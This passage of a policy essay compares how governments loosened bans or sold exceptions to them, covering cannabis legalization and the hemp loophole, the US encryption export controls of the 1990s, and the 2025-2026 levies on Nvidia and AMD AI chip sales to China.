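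A potency tax comes closest to taxing the harm, but it depends on laboratory tests. In *Lessons learnt from alcohol and tobacco for cannabis regulation*, a review for the Swiss government, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2022) suggest taxing the ratio of THC to CBD, because CBD offsets some of the harm THC does. New York began with a potency tax and replaced it in 2024 with a simple 9 percent tax on wholesale sales.

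A cap on licenses works more like Weitzman's quantity limit. Oregon began without one. In 2019 its regulator estimated that growers had supplied enough cannabis to last the state more than six years, and the state later stopped issuing new production licenses. A cap would have kept prices higher, but it would also have given license holders a valuable privilege to defend. California tried to protect small growers by withholding licenses for large farms for five years, but regulators then let one company hold any number of small licenses, which defeated much of the purpose.

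A government-owned company runs every cannabis shop in Quebec. Alberta licenses private shops, while Ontario has private shops and a government-run online store. Ritter and colleagues find that government monopolies on alcohol are associated with less drinking and less harm, and that drinking rose where governments sold their shops to private owners. They recommend a monopoly for cannabis, partly because the state doesn't have to enforce rules on opening hours or advertising against itself. Their evidence is mostly about alcohol. On cannabis, they cite a panel of nine experts who rated a state monopoly best for reducing youth use and excessive use, and a Canadian study that found more shops per head and longer hours where private sellers operated alongside public ones.

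Non-profit clubs are the fourth option. Uruguay lets a registered resident choose one of three sources: growing up to six plants, joining a club of 15 to 45 members, or buying up to 10 grams a week from a pharmacy. The government licenses the few companies that supply the pharmacies, sets the price and bans advertising. Pharmacies began selling in July 2017 at about US$1.30 a gram, and several soon dropped out because their banks, worried about American law, threatened to close their accounts. Germany has allowed clubs of up to 500 members since 2024. When Ritter and colleagues did their review, nobody had compared clubs with other systems on use or harm, so the main argument for clubs is that they have no profit motive.

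### Illegal sales, prices and tax receipts

In 2019, illegal sellers took most of the money Canadians spent on cannabis. Legal cannabis cost about C$10 a gram, and illegal cannabis cost less than C$6. As shops opened and legal prices fell, the illegal share of household spending on cannabis dropped to between a quarter and a third by 2023, according to Statistics Canada's estimates. Illegal sellers' share of the quantity sold is probably larger, because they charge less. If they received 30 percent of spending and charged 30 percent less than legal shops, they would be supplying about 38 percent of the cannabis.

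California has done much worse. Economists working for the state's Department of Cannabis Control estimated that licensed sellers supplied about 38 percent of the cannabis Californians consumed in 2024, six years after legal sales began. Taxes are part of the explanation, since illegal supply limits how high a tax can go, and California adds local levies to its state ones. Access also matters, and more than half of the state's cities and counties do not allow cannabis shops. California has roughly 1,200 shops for 39 million people, while Canada has about three times as many for a similar population. California also had a large illegal industry that had supplied other states for decades and could stay in business without local customers.

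Legalization cut prices sharply wherever growers could compete. The average wholesale flower price that Colorado uses to calculate its excise tax fell from $1,876 a pound at the start of 2014 to less than $800 ten years later. Ritter and colleagues cite estimates of the price elasticity of demand for cannabis between about −0.4 and −0.6. At −0.5, halving the retail price would raise the quantity bought by about 41 percent. Retail prices fall more slowly than wholesale prices, though, because shops also have to pay rent and wages.

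Tax receipts rose at first and then disappointed some states. Colorado collected about $423 million from cannabis taxes and fees in 2021 and about $255 million in 2024, a fall of 40 percent. The end of the pandemic boom, lower prices and new shops in neighboring New Mexico all contributed. Colorado's cannabis revenue is well under 1 percent of the state budget. California has raised around $1 billion a year. In Canada, federal and provincial governments together earned about C$1.9 billion in the year to March 2023, including the profits of public wholesalers and shops.

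### Use and harm

American household surveys counted about 0.9 million people who used cannabis daily or nearly every day in 1992 and 17.7 million in 2022. Use was rising well before the first recreational cannabis shop opened, and people may have become more willing to admit to it. Caulkins describes three reviews of looser cannabis laws that found more poisonings, more use by adults and more drivers in crashes who tested positive for the drug. Other reviews found small or inconsistent effects. He considers the effects of the laws certainly small compared with the growth in use over the whole period.

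Economists have found little credible evidence that medical cannabis laws raised teenage use, and fairly convincing evidence that young adults drank less after them. The evidence on opioid deaths is harder to interpret. These findings can't settle the effects of recreational sales, because a medical program with a few shops is a smaller change than a retail industry with advertising and falling prices.

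The clearest evidence of harm concerns small children. After Canada legalized cannabis in 2018, hospital admissions of children poisoned by it rose in the larger provinces. They rose much further in Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia once shops there began selling gummies and chocolates. Quebec, which did not allow those products, had no second increase. Because the provinces legalized on the same day but allowed different products, the comparison is a fairly good test of that one rule. It also suggests that some of the harm people attribute to legalization comes from allowing these products, which a legislature can decide separately.

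### Lobbying and the strict alternatives

Kilmer said in RAND's *Your Questions About Marijuana Legalization, Answered* (2016) that he understood why cautious people worry about creating an industry that will eventually fight regulation and taxes. Colorado's experience gives some support to that worry. *Cannabis industry lobbying in the Colorado state legislature in fiscal years 2010–2021* found that after legalization the industry hired lobbyists, obscured the source of its funding and built alliances with related businesses, as tobacco and alcohol companies had done. In at least one case, lawmakers developed a policy without involving public-health advocates. The state ended up licensing places where customers can consume cannabis indoors and exempting them from its clean-air laws.

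This study covers only one state and can't show what rules Colorado would have had without the lobbying. But the pattern is familiar from alcohol and tobacco. Ritter and colleagues also find that companies in those industries respond to taxes by creating products that fall into a lower tax band, or by absorbing the tax to keep their customers.

The usual reply is that lobbying is a problem with the commercial model, and that Kilmer's own research describes many options between prohibition and for-profit sale. Quebec and Uruguay have put two of them into practice. Quebec also caps THC at 30 percent and for years kept vapes out of its shops. It has the lowest rate of cannabis use of any province, although its rate was already below the national average before legalization.

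Caulkins is right that such a system is easier to design than to enact. Quebec already had a public company selling wine and spirits, so a public cannabis company was a familiar idea there. Uruguay had no cannabis firms to object. An American state with hundreds of licensed medical shops would have to buy them out or close them. A government that wants a managed market therefore has a much better chance of getting one before its exemption has produced an industry.

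Strict systems also loosen, even without much lobbying. Uruguay's pharmacies first sold cannabis with about 2 percent THC, and many users kept buying stronger cannabis illegally. The government has since added stronger varieties, the latest with up to 20 percent THC.

### The medical exemption reaches federal law

On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical cannabis from Schedule I to Schedule III, a category for drugs with accepted medical uses and a lower risk of abuse. The order also covered FDA-approved cannabis products. The Justice Department (2026) explained the change as recognition that states had long regulated medical cannabis. Federal officials were thus citing the industry that had grown under the exemption, thirty years after Proposition 215, as a reason to legalize it.

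The order saves the businesses it covers a lot of money in taxes. Since 1982, federal tax law has forbidden anyone selling a Schedule I or II drug to deduct ordinary expenses such as rent and wages. A shop with $1 million in sales that pays $600,000 for its stock and $300,000 for everything else makes a profit of $100,000. Because it can deduct only the stock, it owes the 21 percent corporate tax on $400,000, which is $84,000. If its cannabis were in Schedule III, it would owe $21,000. Cannabis sold to all adults remains in Schedule I, so shops selling it still pay the higher amount.

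Medical marijuana businesses have to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to get the protections of federal rescheduling, so the federal government now runs a licensing system for part of a trade it otherwise bans. *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections* (Angell, 2026) reports that the agency had approved more than 900 applicants in seven states but turned down others in at least six states and Washington, D.C. Some cannabis companies have sued over the conditions, which the DEA defended in court on November 23 (Angell, 2026, *DEA Pushes Back Against Marijuana Businesses' Legal Challenges To New Rescheduling Rules*). A drug-testing trade association and a pharmaceutical company have also sued, opposing the change itself, and in September a federal appeals court refused to suspend it while that case continues.

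The separate question of whether to move all cannabis to Schedule III was still open in early December 2026. The DEA held a hearing on it over the summer. A Government Accountability Office report then led some people to declare the process dead, but Berlin and Caceres (2026), lawyers at Dentons, call the delay a procedural pause in *The Marijuana Rescheduling Process Has Been Delayed—But Not Derailed*. Even rescheduling all cannabis would not legalize adult sales, because Schedule III drugs still require a prescription.

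### The hemp loophole

In 2018 Congress created another exemption, apparently without realizing how large it was. That year's Farm Bill legalized hemp, which it defined as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight. Legislators had fiber, seed and CBD in mind, and the limit suits a crop. But because it is a percentage of weight, it allows large doses in food and drinks. A 4-gram gummy can contain 12 milligrams of THC and stay within the limit, and a 355-gram can of soda could contain more than 1,000. A standard dose in a licensed Colorado shop is 10 milligrams. The definition also set no limit on other intoxicating compounds, some of which manufacturers make from CBD.

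Intoxicating hemp products soon spread to gas stations, convenience stores and smoke shops, including in states that ban cannabis. Sellers needed no cannabis license and paid no cannabis tax. The DEA argued that some synthetic compounds fell outside the exemption, but several federal courts disagreed, according to NORML's *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026).

Congress closed the loophole in a November 2025 government funding law that gave the industry a year to prepare. The ban on compounds that the plant cannot produce naturally took effect on November 12, 2026. Congress postponed the broader rule, a limit of 0.4 milligrams of total THC per container, to December 11. That limit would outlaw nearly all the remaining intoxicating products.

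The year's delay gave opponents time to organize, including hemp farmers in 13 states, the delivery company DoorDash and the Veterans of Foreign Wars. Most are asking for regulation instead of the ban. On November 17 Senators Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Hemp Guardrails Act, which would do that (Cannabis Business Times' *US Senators Finalize Plan to Rescue Hemp Products From Ban* (2026)). The White House has asked Congress to keep certain hemp products legal through the year-end funding bill, while 14 Republican senators have urged President Trump to let the ban take effect (Angell's *White House Asks Congress To Keep Hemp Products Legal* (2026)). Thailand also restricted its cannabis trade again after opening it. American hemp sellers had seven years to build a national market before Congress acted, and they were still lobbying in the first week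 of December.

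## Losing technical control: US encryption exports, 1992 to 2000

The United States did not tax exports of strong encryption before or after it lifted its ban on them, so forgone revenue, which helped to end Prohibition, played no part. The pressure to lift the ban came from foreign competitors, American software companies, the courts and the growing speed of computers.

### What the government controlled

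Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure and a secret number, called a key. Anyone who knows the procedure can try every possible key, but each bit added to the key's length doubles the time this takes. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days that January, using one $83,000 graphics computer. The machine could have tried all the possible 40-bit keys in 15 days. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken roughly 2,700 years, and trying every 128-bit key would have taken far longer than the age of the universe.

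For decades after the Second World War, armies and governments bought nearly all the world's encryption equipment. The United States therefore put encryption on its Munitions List, the register of military goods whose export the State Department licenses. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on licensing decisions. The council, which advises the government on science, found that the controls served both to slow the spread of strong encryption and to give officials a detailed look at commercial products and some influence over their design. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose the ability to read foreign messages, but wanted to delay the loss.

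### A license that worked as a ban

Any company could apply for a license to export strong encryption, but the State Department could take as long as it liked and refuse for reasons as general as the national interest. It did not have to consider whether the buyer could get a similar product elsewhere, and no court could review its decision. A license also had to name the customer, which a company selling software through shops and resellers could not do. Officials usually approved strong products for banks and for the foreign offices of American companies. Almost everyone else abroad had to buy a weak American product or a foreign one.

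In the 1998 fiscal year, after several relaxations of the rules, the Commerce Department received 1,753 applications to export encryption and denied 13, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*. These figures understate the effect of the controls, because companies avoided refusals by weakening their products before they applied. One told the council that it had removed every cryptographic function from a product, including some that the rules allowed. Vendors also told the council that they had good reason not to criticize officials whose approval they needed.

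The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited it. American software companies made about half their sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape did offer two versions of its web browser, and the boxed one, sold only in the United States and Canada, could use 128-bit keys. Far more Americans used the free download, which had 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that officials came to value the controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that wanted looser rules, but Americans who downloaded Netscape's browser did get weaker encryption, whether or not officials intended it.

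### Offers of weak or recoverable encryption

The first big concession to ordinary software came in 1992. The NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, agreed on quick export approval for products that used either of two RSA algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits. The council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

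Diffie and Landau doubt that 40-bit encryption pleased either side. In 1992 a personal computer could crack a 40-bit message in about a month, so the encryption was too weak to protect personnel records or product plans. Yet even weak encryption would have troubled the NSA if enough people had used it. An agency that scans large volumes of traffic has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, so it cannot spend a month on each one.

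In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephone calls strong encryption while still allowing wiretaps. AT&T had announced a telephone that encrypted calls, and officials feared that phones like it would defeat court-authorized wiretaps. The chip would encrypt calls with an 80-bit algorithm from the NSA, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key for use with legal authority, an arrangement called key escrow.

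Nearly all the written comments on the Clipper proposal opposed it, according to the National Research Council, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. That spring Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) call this the final blow in *Doomed to Repeat History?*. Few people bought the AT&T phone that contained the chip. Foreign customers in particular had little reason to want a phone whose keys the American government held.

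Officials then tried to get access to keys through the export rules. At the end of December 1996, following an executive order by President Clinton, commercial encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control. A company could now export a product with any key length after a single review if the police could recover the key or the original text when the law allowed. A company without such a product could export 56-bit encryption for two years if it submitted a business plan for developing one.

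This was the closest the policy came to charging for permission, though the government sought access to keys instead of money. Otherwise, the system changed less than the move to the Commerce Department suggested. The executive order waived the department's usual duty to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, and Diffie and Landau report that staff moved from the State Department to run the new system.

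Key recovery did not catch on, and the government gradually stopped asking for it. In September 1998 it allowed exports of strong encryption to banks and other financial institutions in 45 countries, including the world's 100 largest banks. Rules published on December 31 let companies export 56-bit products to all but a few embargoed countries without promising to support key recovery. The rules also allowed exports of 128-bit products to insurers, health organizations and online merchants in much the same group of 45 countries, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) describes.

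Banks had received favorable treatment since well before 1992 because officials thought the financial system deserved strong protection. The council saw in 1996 that this exemption would be hard to limit to banks, because once people shopped online, messages between all sorts of businesses and customers would include payment details and need the same protection as a bank transfer. The bank exemption made the next one easier to justify, much as medical cannabis did for adult sales, though the argument for extending the encryption exemption was stronger.

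### Reviews in place of licenses

On September 16, 1999, the White House announced that it would drop key-length limits for most buyers. Companies and privacy groups criticized the draft regulations, and the Commerce Department loosened them further before publishing them on January 14, 2000.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to any buyer outside government, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Companies could also export retail products, such as ordinary browsers, to foreign governments. In practice, the new process was closer to registration than to the old licensing. A company submitted its product for a technical review and could start selling it abroad after 30 days unless the bureau objected. The bureau wrote that the review was for classifying products,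 not for delaying or denying sales. For some products, the company then had to report its sales.

A second rule, published in October 2000, removed the 30-day wait for the 15 members of the European Union and eight other countries, and let government buyers there receive nearly everything.

| Rule | What companies could export | To whom | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Keys of up to 40 bits, two algorithms | General public | Approval of each product |
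| December 1996 | Any key length, if recoverable | Most buyers | One review |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | Most buyers | Plan for key recovery; two years only |
| September and December 1998 | Any key length | Banks, then insurers, health organizations and online merchants, in about 45 countries | One review |
| December 1998 | 56 bits | Most buyers | One review |
| January 2000 | Any key length | Buyers outside government; governments too for retail products | One review, 30-day wait, some reporting |
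| October 2000 | Any key length | All buyers in 23 countries | Review request, no wait |

License applications fell by 37 percent in the 2000 fiscal year, to 1,094, although the January rule was in force for less than nine months of that year. In those months, the Bureau of Export Administration processed 680 requests for technical review of strong encryption, according to its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

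### Why the controls gave way

Industry mainly argued that foreigners could already buy strong encryption from other countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research.

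A count of foreign products exaggerates how easily buyers could replace American ones. The council read brochures for products listed in an earlier version of the survey and found serious flaws in the products. One British program accepted keys one character long. The company that compiled the list had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products on it. Most of the listed products were also separate security tools, which people use less than encryption built into their ordinary software. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. In 1996 the council concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, but it could not say by how much, because few Americans chose to encrypt anything either.

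But these flaws did not protect American sales. The export bureau acknowledged that few customers tested a product's encryption before buying and that most chose by price, features and advertised strength. A mediocre foreign product advertising 128 bits could therefore outsell a good American one advertising 40. In 1998 a Commerce Department advisory committee gave the example of Brokat, a German company that had scarcely existed four years earlier. Brokat won half of Europe's internet banking market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and then moved into other kinds of online commerce. The example suggests that the controls could cost American companies much more than their encryption sales.

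George Washington University, where Hoffman worked, says in its *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* that the survey "arguably" contributed to the change in policy. The survey came out three months before the White House announcement, but the government had been loosening its controls since 1996. The October 2000 rule is better evidence that foreign competition mattered. In the Federal Register (2000), the bureau said that the European Union had just eased its own export rules and that American companies should not be at a disadvantage.

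The United States lifted its limits on mass-market encryption exports even after other governments had agreed to control them. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. This closed a loophole that had let members export such software freely. Nine months later the United States announced that it would lift its own limits on those products. Either officials did not expect other members to apply the 64-bit limit strictly, or pressure at home had become more important.

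**Free software.** In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated the case for more than a year, then dropped it without explanation. MIT Press published the program's source code, its human-readable text, as a book in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not try to stop it. The Commerce Department's rules, which replaced the State Department's at the end of 1996, covered code on a disk but exempted the same code in print, though the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

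The council thought hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download encryption software, but few companies would rely on a program with no established vendor behind it. Free software therefore did little to spread encryption among ordinary users at first. It mattered more to people with a strong reason to hide their messages, which were the messages intelligence agencies most wanted to read. Major powers didn't need PGP, since they made their own encryption.

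As computers get faster, a key of a given length becomes easier to break, so a fixed limit on key length becomes stricter each year. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The key was for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had recommended to businesses since 1977. Two months later, the administration announced that it would free 56-bit exports.

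The machine probably meant that the government gave up less by making that concession, since the NSA could surely build something better. It also made the concession less valuable to industry. Grimmett (2001) notes in *Encryption Export Controls* that by June 1999 witnesses from Microsoft and a security company were telling Congress that 128 bits was the minimum for new internet applications. A 56-bit limit no longer worked as a compromise, so the government had to choose between freeing strong encryption and continuing to ban it.

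Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish the source code, the academic paper about it, or a set of instructions in English. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that source code is a form of expression and that this licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The judges objected to much the same features that had made the license work as a ban: officials had almost unlimited discretion, they could delay indefinitely, and applicants could not go to court.

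A stay had kept the regulations in force during the appeal. On September 30, 1999, two weeks after the White House announcement, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption code on a course website, lost in a lower court. In April 2000, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech. But it said that national security could outweigh that protection, and it returned the case to the lower court because the regulations had changed.

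Neither decision struck down the controls for good, and both concerned source code, while companies mostly sell compiled programs that only a computer can read. The cases may have helped win lenient treatment for published source code in the January 2000 rule, which required only an email to the bureau with the code's internet address. The bureau itself said it was taking account of open-source development. The rulings do not explain why Microsoft and Netscape could suddenly sell browsers with strong encryption abroad.

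The companies that wanted to export encryption were large, legal and easy to organize, unlike the bootleggers of the 1920s. IBM, Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Sun and Citigroup were among those that sent comments on the January 2000 rule to the Bureau of Export Administration. Kehl and colleagues, who favor strong encryption, give much of the credit for the policy change to an alliance between such companies, privacy groups and technical experts.

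Their supporters in Congress introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have forced the government to relax export controls further. More than half the members of the House co-sponsored it. By the summer of 1999, three House committees had approved versions of the bill, and the Senate Commerce Committee had approved a milder one. But the House Armed Services and Intelligence committees rewrote the SAFE Act to be much more restrictive, so it was far from certain to pass, and neither chamber voted on it.

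The timing fits this explanation best. The administration made its largest concession just after the committees had acted, and the bills went no further. By changing the rules itself, it kept the technical reviews and the power to tighten the rules later, which an act of Congress might have taken away. Lobbying would have been less persuasive, though, without foreign competitors such as Brokat, which gave legislators an example of business going abroad.

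**Expert advice.** The council's committee included people from law, intelligence and computer science, and a former deputy secretary of state chaired it. In 1996 it advised the government to allow 56-bit exports and to relax the controls gradually without abolishing them. It judged that widespread use of encryption was inevitable and would do more good than harm. That autumn the administration allowed 56-bit exports only from companies that promised to work on key recovery, a condition the council had not recommended. The administration dropped that condition two years later. The advice gave critics a respectable source to cite, but it had little visible effect on the next decision, and the council seems to have predicted the later changes more than it caused them.

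### What survived, and what the weak versions cost

The 2000 rules kept the embargo on the seven countries. Companies still needed a license to sell tools for breaking encryption, or to sell specialized products to most foreign governments. Later changes mostly simplified these controls. Even the attacks of September 11, 2001 did not bring back the old limits, as Diffie and Landau observed the following year in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

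In 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the renamed export bureau that now also licenses AI chips, removed the special exception for key recovery as obsolete. The same rule dropped some notification requirements, exempted more exports from review and reporting, and added countries to the list that received favorable treatment. The Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) estimated that these changes would save the public about $14,000 a year in paperwork and the government about $5,000. The Commerce, State and Defense departments said they would keep reviewing the controls.

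The weak encryption outlasted the rules that had required it. Under the 1992 terms, exported software could use public keys of at most 512 bits to exchange its 40-bit secret keys. (Public keys have to be much longer than secret ones to give the same protection.) Browsers and web servers therefore included a weak "export-grade" mode for foreign users. After 2000 hardly anyone needed this mode, but many programs kept it so that they could still connect to older software.

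In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this leftover mode. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could trick both into using export-grade keys, break the encryption, and read or alter the traffic. By then, breaking a 512-bit public key took only hours of rented computing. Many popular websites were vulnerable, including the NSA's public site. Browser makers and website operators had to find and disable the old mode, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring it. Americans were exposed too, although the law had always allowed them to use strong encryption.

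## Selling exceptions to a ban: AI chips for China

The United States freed exports of strong encryption without charging for permission. In August 2025, by contrast, Nvidia and AMD, the main American designers of AI chips, agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain models to China. The government had restricted those models four months earlier because they might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and taking a share of the revenue did not reduce that risk.

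### Fifteen percent of very little

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a license to send the fastest AI chips to China, and normally refused to grant one. Nvidia made slower versions for Chinese customers. A year later the government tightened the limits to cover those too, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but quick at moving data in and out of memory, so it is better at running finished AI models than at training new ones.

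On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it could not use elsewhere. Three months later the administration quietly reversed itself, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The administration issued the licenses in August, after the companies agreed to pay. Trump said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent and settled for 15.

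Economists usually defend a levy on a harmful product as corrective. The government estimates how much harm each unit does to other people and charges that amount, so that only buyers who value the product more than the harm will pay. The 15 percent rate was negotiated, not based on an estimate of harm, and it was the same whether the buyer was a video app or a company with military customers.

The levy also raised very little. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15 percent levy would have raised about $7.5 million. The company told investors that U.S. officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

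### The H200 and the 25 percent

Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that he called the payment a tariff. The government had raised its percentage while allowing sales of a much better chip. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by total processing performance, the measure that the export rules use.

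The January 2026 rule that moved H200 applications to case-by-case review set many conditions, which the law firm Mayer Brown lists in *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026). An exporter has to show that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers, that the buyer has procedures to keep out forbidden users, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. The total computing power the exporter sends to China and Macau must also stay below half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States.

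These conditions are somewhat related to the danger, but the 25 percent levy is not. The cap is a quantity limit, which Weitzman's analysis supports when damage might rise sharply, though the government tied it to American sales and not to an estimate of how much computing power in China would be too much.

### Why the money comes from an import tariff

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." This binds Congress as well as the president, so no new law could authorize a tax on exports. Calling the payment a fee would have done little to avoid this ban. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much a shipper uses the port. A percentage of Nvidia's revenue is similarly unrelated to the cost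 of processing a license. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids the government to charge any fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application.

The 15 percent payments from Nvidia and AMD look much like a tax, because the companies were paying for licenses that the government could refuse. The administration might have argued that the payments were voluntary. In August 2025 the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details.

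The president can, however, restrict or tax imports that threaten national security, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips shipped directly from there to China would not pass through American customs, but the January rule's testing requirement brings them to the United States first. On January 14, a day after the Commerce Department issued the rule, Trump signed a proclamation putting a 25 percent duty on the chips when they arrive.

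According to Mayer Brown, the proclamation narrowly defines the chips subject to the duty. One category covers chips with a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, the other between 20,800 and 21,100, each with its own range of memory speeds. The H200 fits the first and AMD's MI325X the second. The proclamation exempts imports for American data centers, startups, research, repairs, consumer products, industry and government, so the duty falls mostly on chips headed for another country. The duty is not limited to chips bound for China, so a company that imports an H200 into the United States and sells it to a customer in Germany owes it too.

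Importers who re-export goods can usually reclaim nearly all the duty they paid, so the arrangement raises money only if the government withholds that refund. Withholding it makes the duty look even more like a tax on exports. A court might agree, because judges in export-tax cases have looked at what a charge does as well as its name. But someone has to bring the case, and the obvious plaintiff, Nvidia, would be suing over the price of licenses it still wants. Companies that sold encryption in the 1990s had the same reason not to object.

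### Beijing limits its own companies

Chinese technology companies wanted the H200, but their own government restricted purchases, whereas in most of the earlier cases buyers appeared as soon as the law let them. Chinese customs stopped clearing the chips in January, according to reports that Mayer Brown cites, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary. By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July officials in Beijing reportedly told some companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all, but should run the models on Chinese processors where possible.

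AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, found that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong. Beijing withheld approval because it was reluctant to depend on American technology. It could reasonably doubt that the supply would last, since Washington had restricted the H20 in April 2025 and released it in July.

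Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This was about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported in its results. The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips, which comes from two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with these sales. If Nvidia had sold all of them that quarter, they would have cost $4,000 each, when an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may have booked some of them in earlier quarters or may still own them, or the estimate may be too high.

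On November 17 Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, and the company was under pressure in Washington over chip smuggling, so Beijing's restrictions may not have been the only reason for the halt.

Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. These cards are weak enough to comply with the export rules. The licensed trade was therefore small compared with the trade in products that stay under the limits.

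### Does the levy give the government a stake?

As with state lotteries, one objection to the arrangement is that a government that takes a share of sales has a reason to want more of them. So far the share has been tiny. Even if the 25 percent duty had applied to the full selling price, it would have raised $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales, or roughly a hundredth of one percent of a year's federal revenue. Liquor taxes brought in 9 percent in 1934. Huang said in August 2025 that China could be a $50 billion market for Nvidia that year. A quarter of that would still have been only about a quarter of one percent of federal revenue, which is unlikely to matter much to Treasury officials.

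The objection is stronger as a point about credibility. If an H200 in China endangers American security, a payment to the Treasury does not remove the danger, and if the chip is harmless there, the sale did not need to be banned. Accepting the money makes it harder to tell whether officials believe the sales are dangerous. It also makes it harder to persuade the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make the machines for producing advanced chips, to give up their own sales to China on security grounds.

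Defenders of the sales usually argue that they help American technology compete, not that they raise revenue. Huang argues that keeping American chips out would give Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, a protected home market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei would use the income to develop better chips, and Chinese programmers would write software for Huawei's products instead of Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, likewise said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment for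 making them.

Much of this disagreement is about whether Huawei's sales are limited by demand or by manufacturing capacity. If Huawei is short of customers, an H200 sold in China probably takes a sale from it. If it is short of manufacturing capacity, which American controls on chipmaking equipment aim to restrict, it can already sell everything it makes, so each H200 adds to China's computing power.

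Prices suggest a shortage of capacity. By the end of October, resellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Part of the increase probably reflects the worldwide shortage of AI chips and memory, but buyers would be unlikely to pay so much if Chinese chips were plentiful and nearly as good. Beijing's behavior supports Huang's argument. Chinese officials were holding back chips that their own companies badly wanted, which makes little sense unless they thought the imports would hurt domestic chipmakers.

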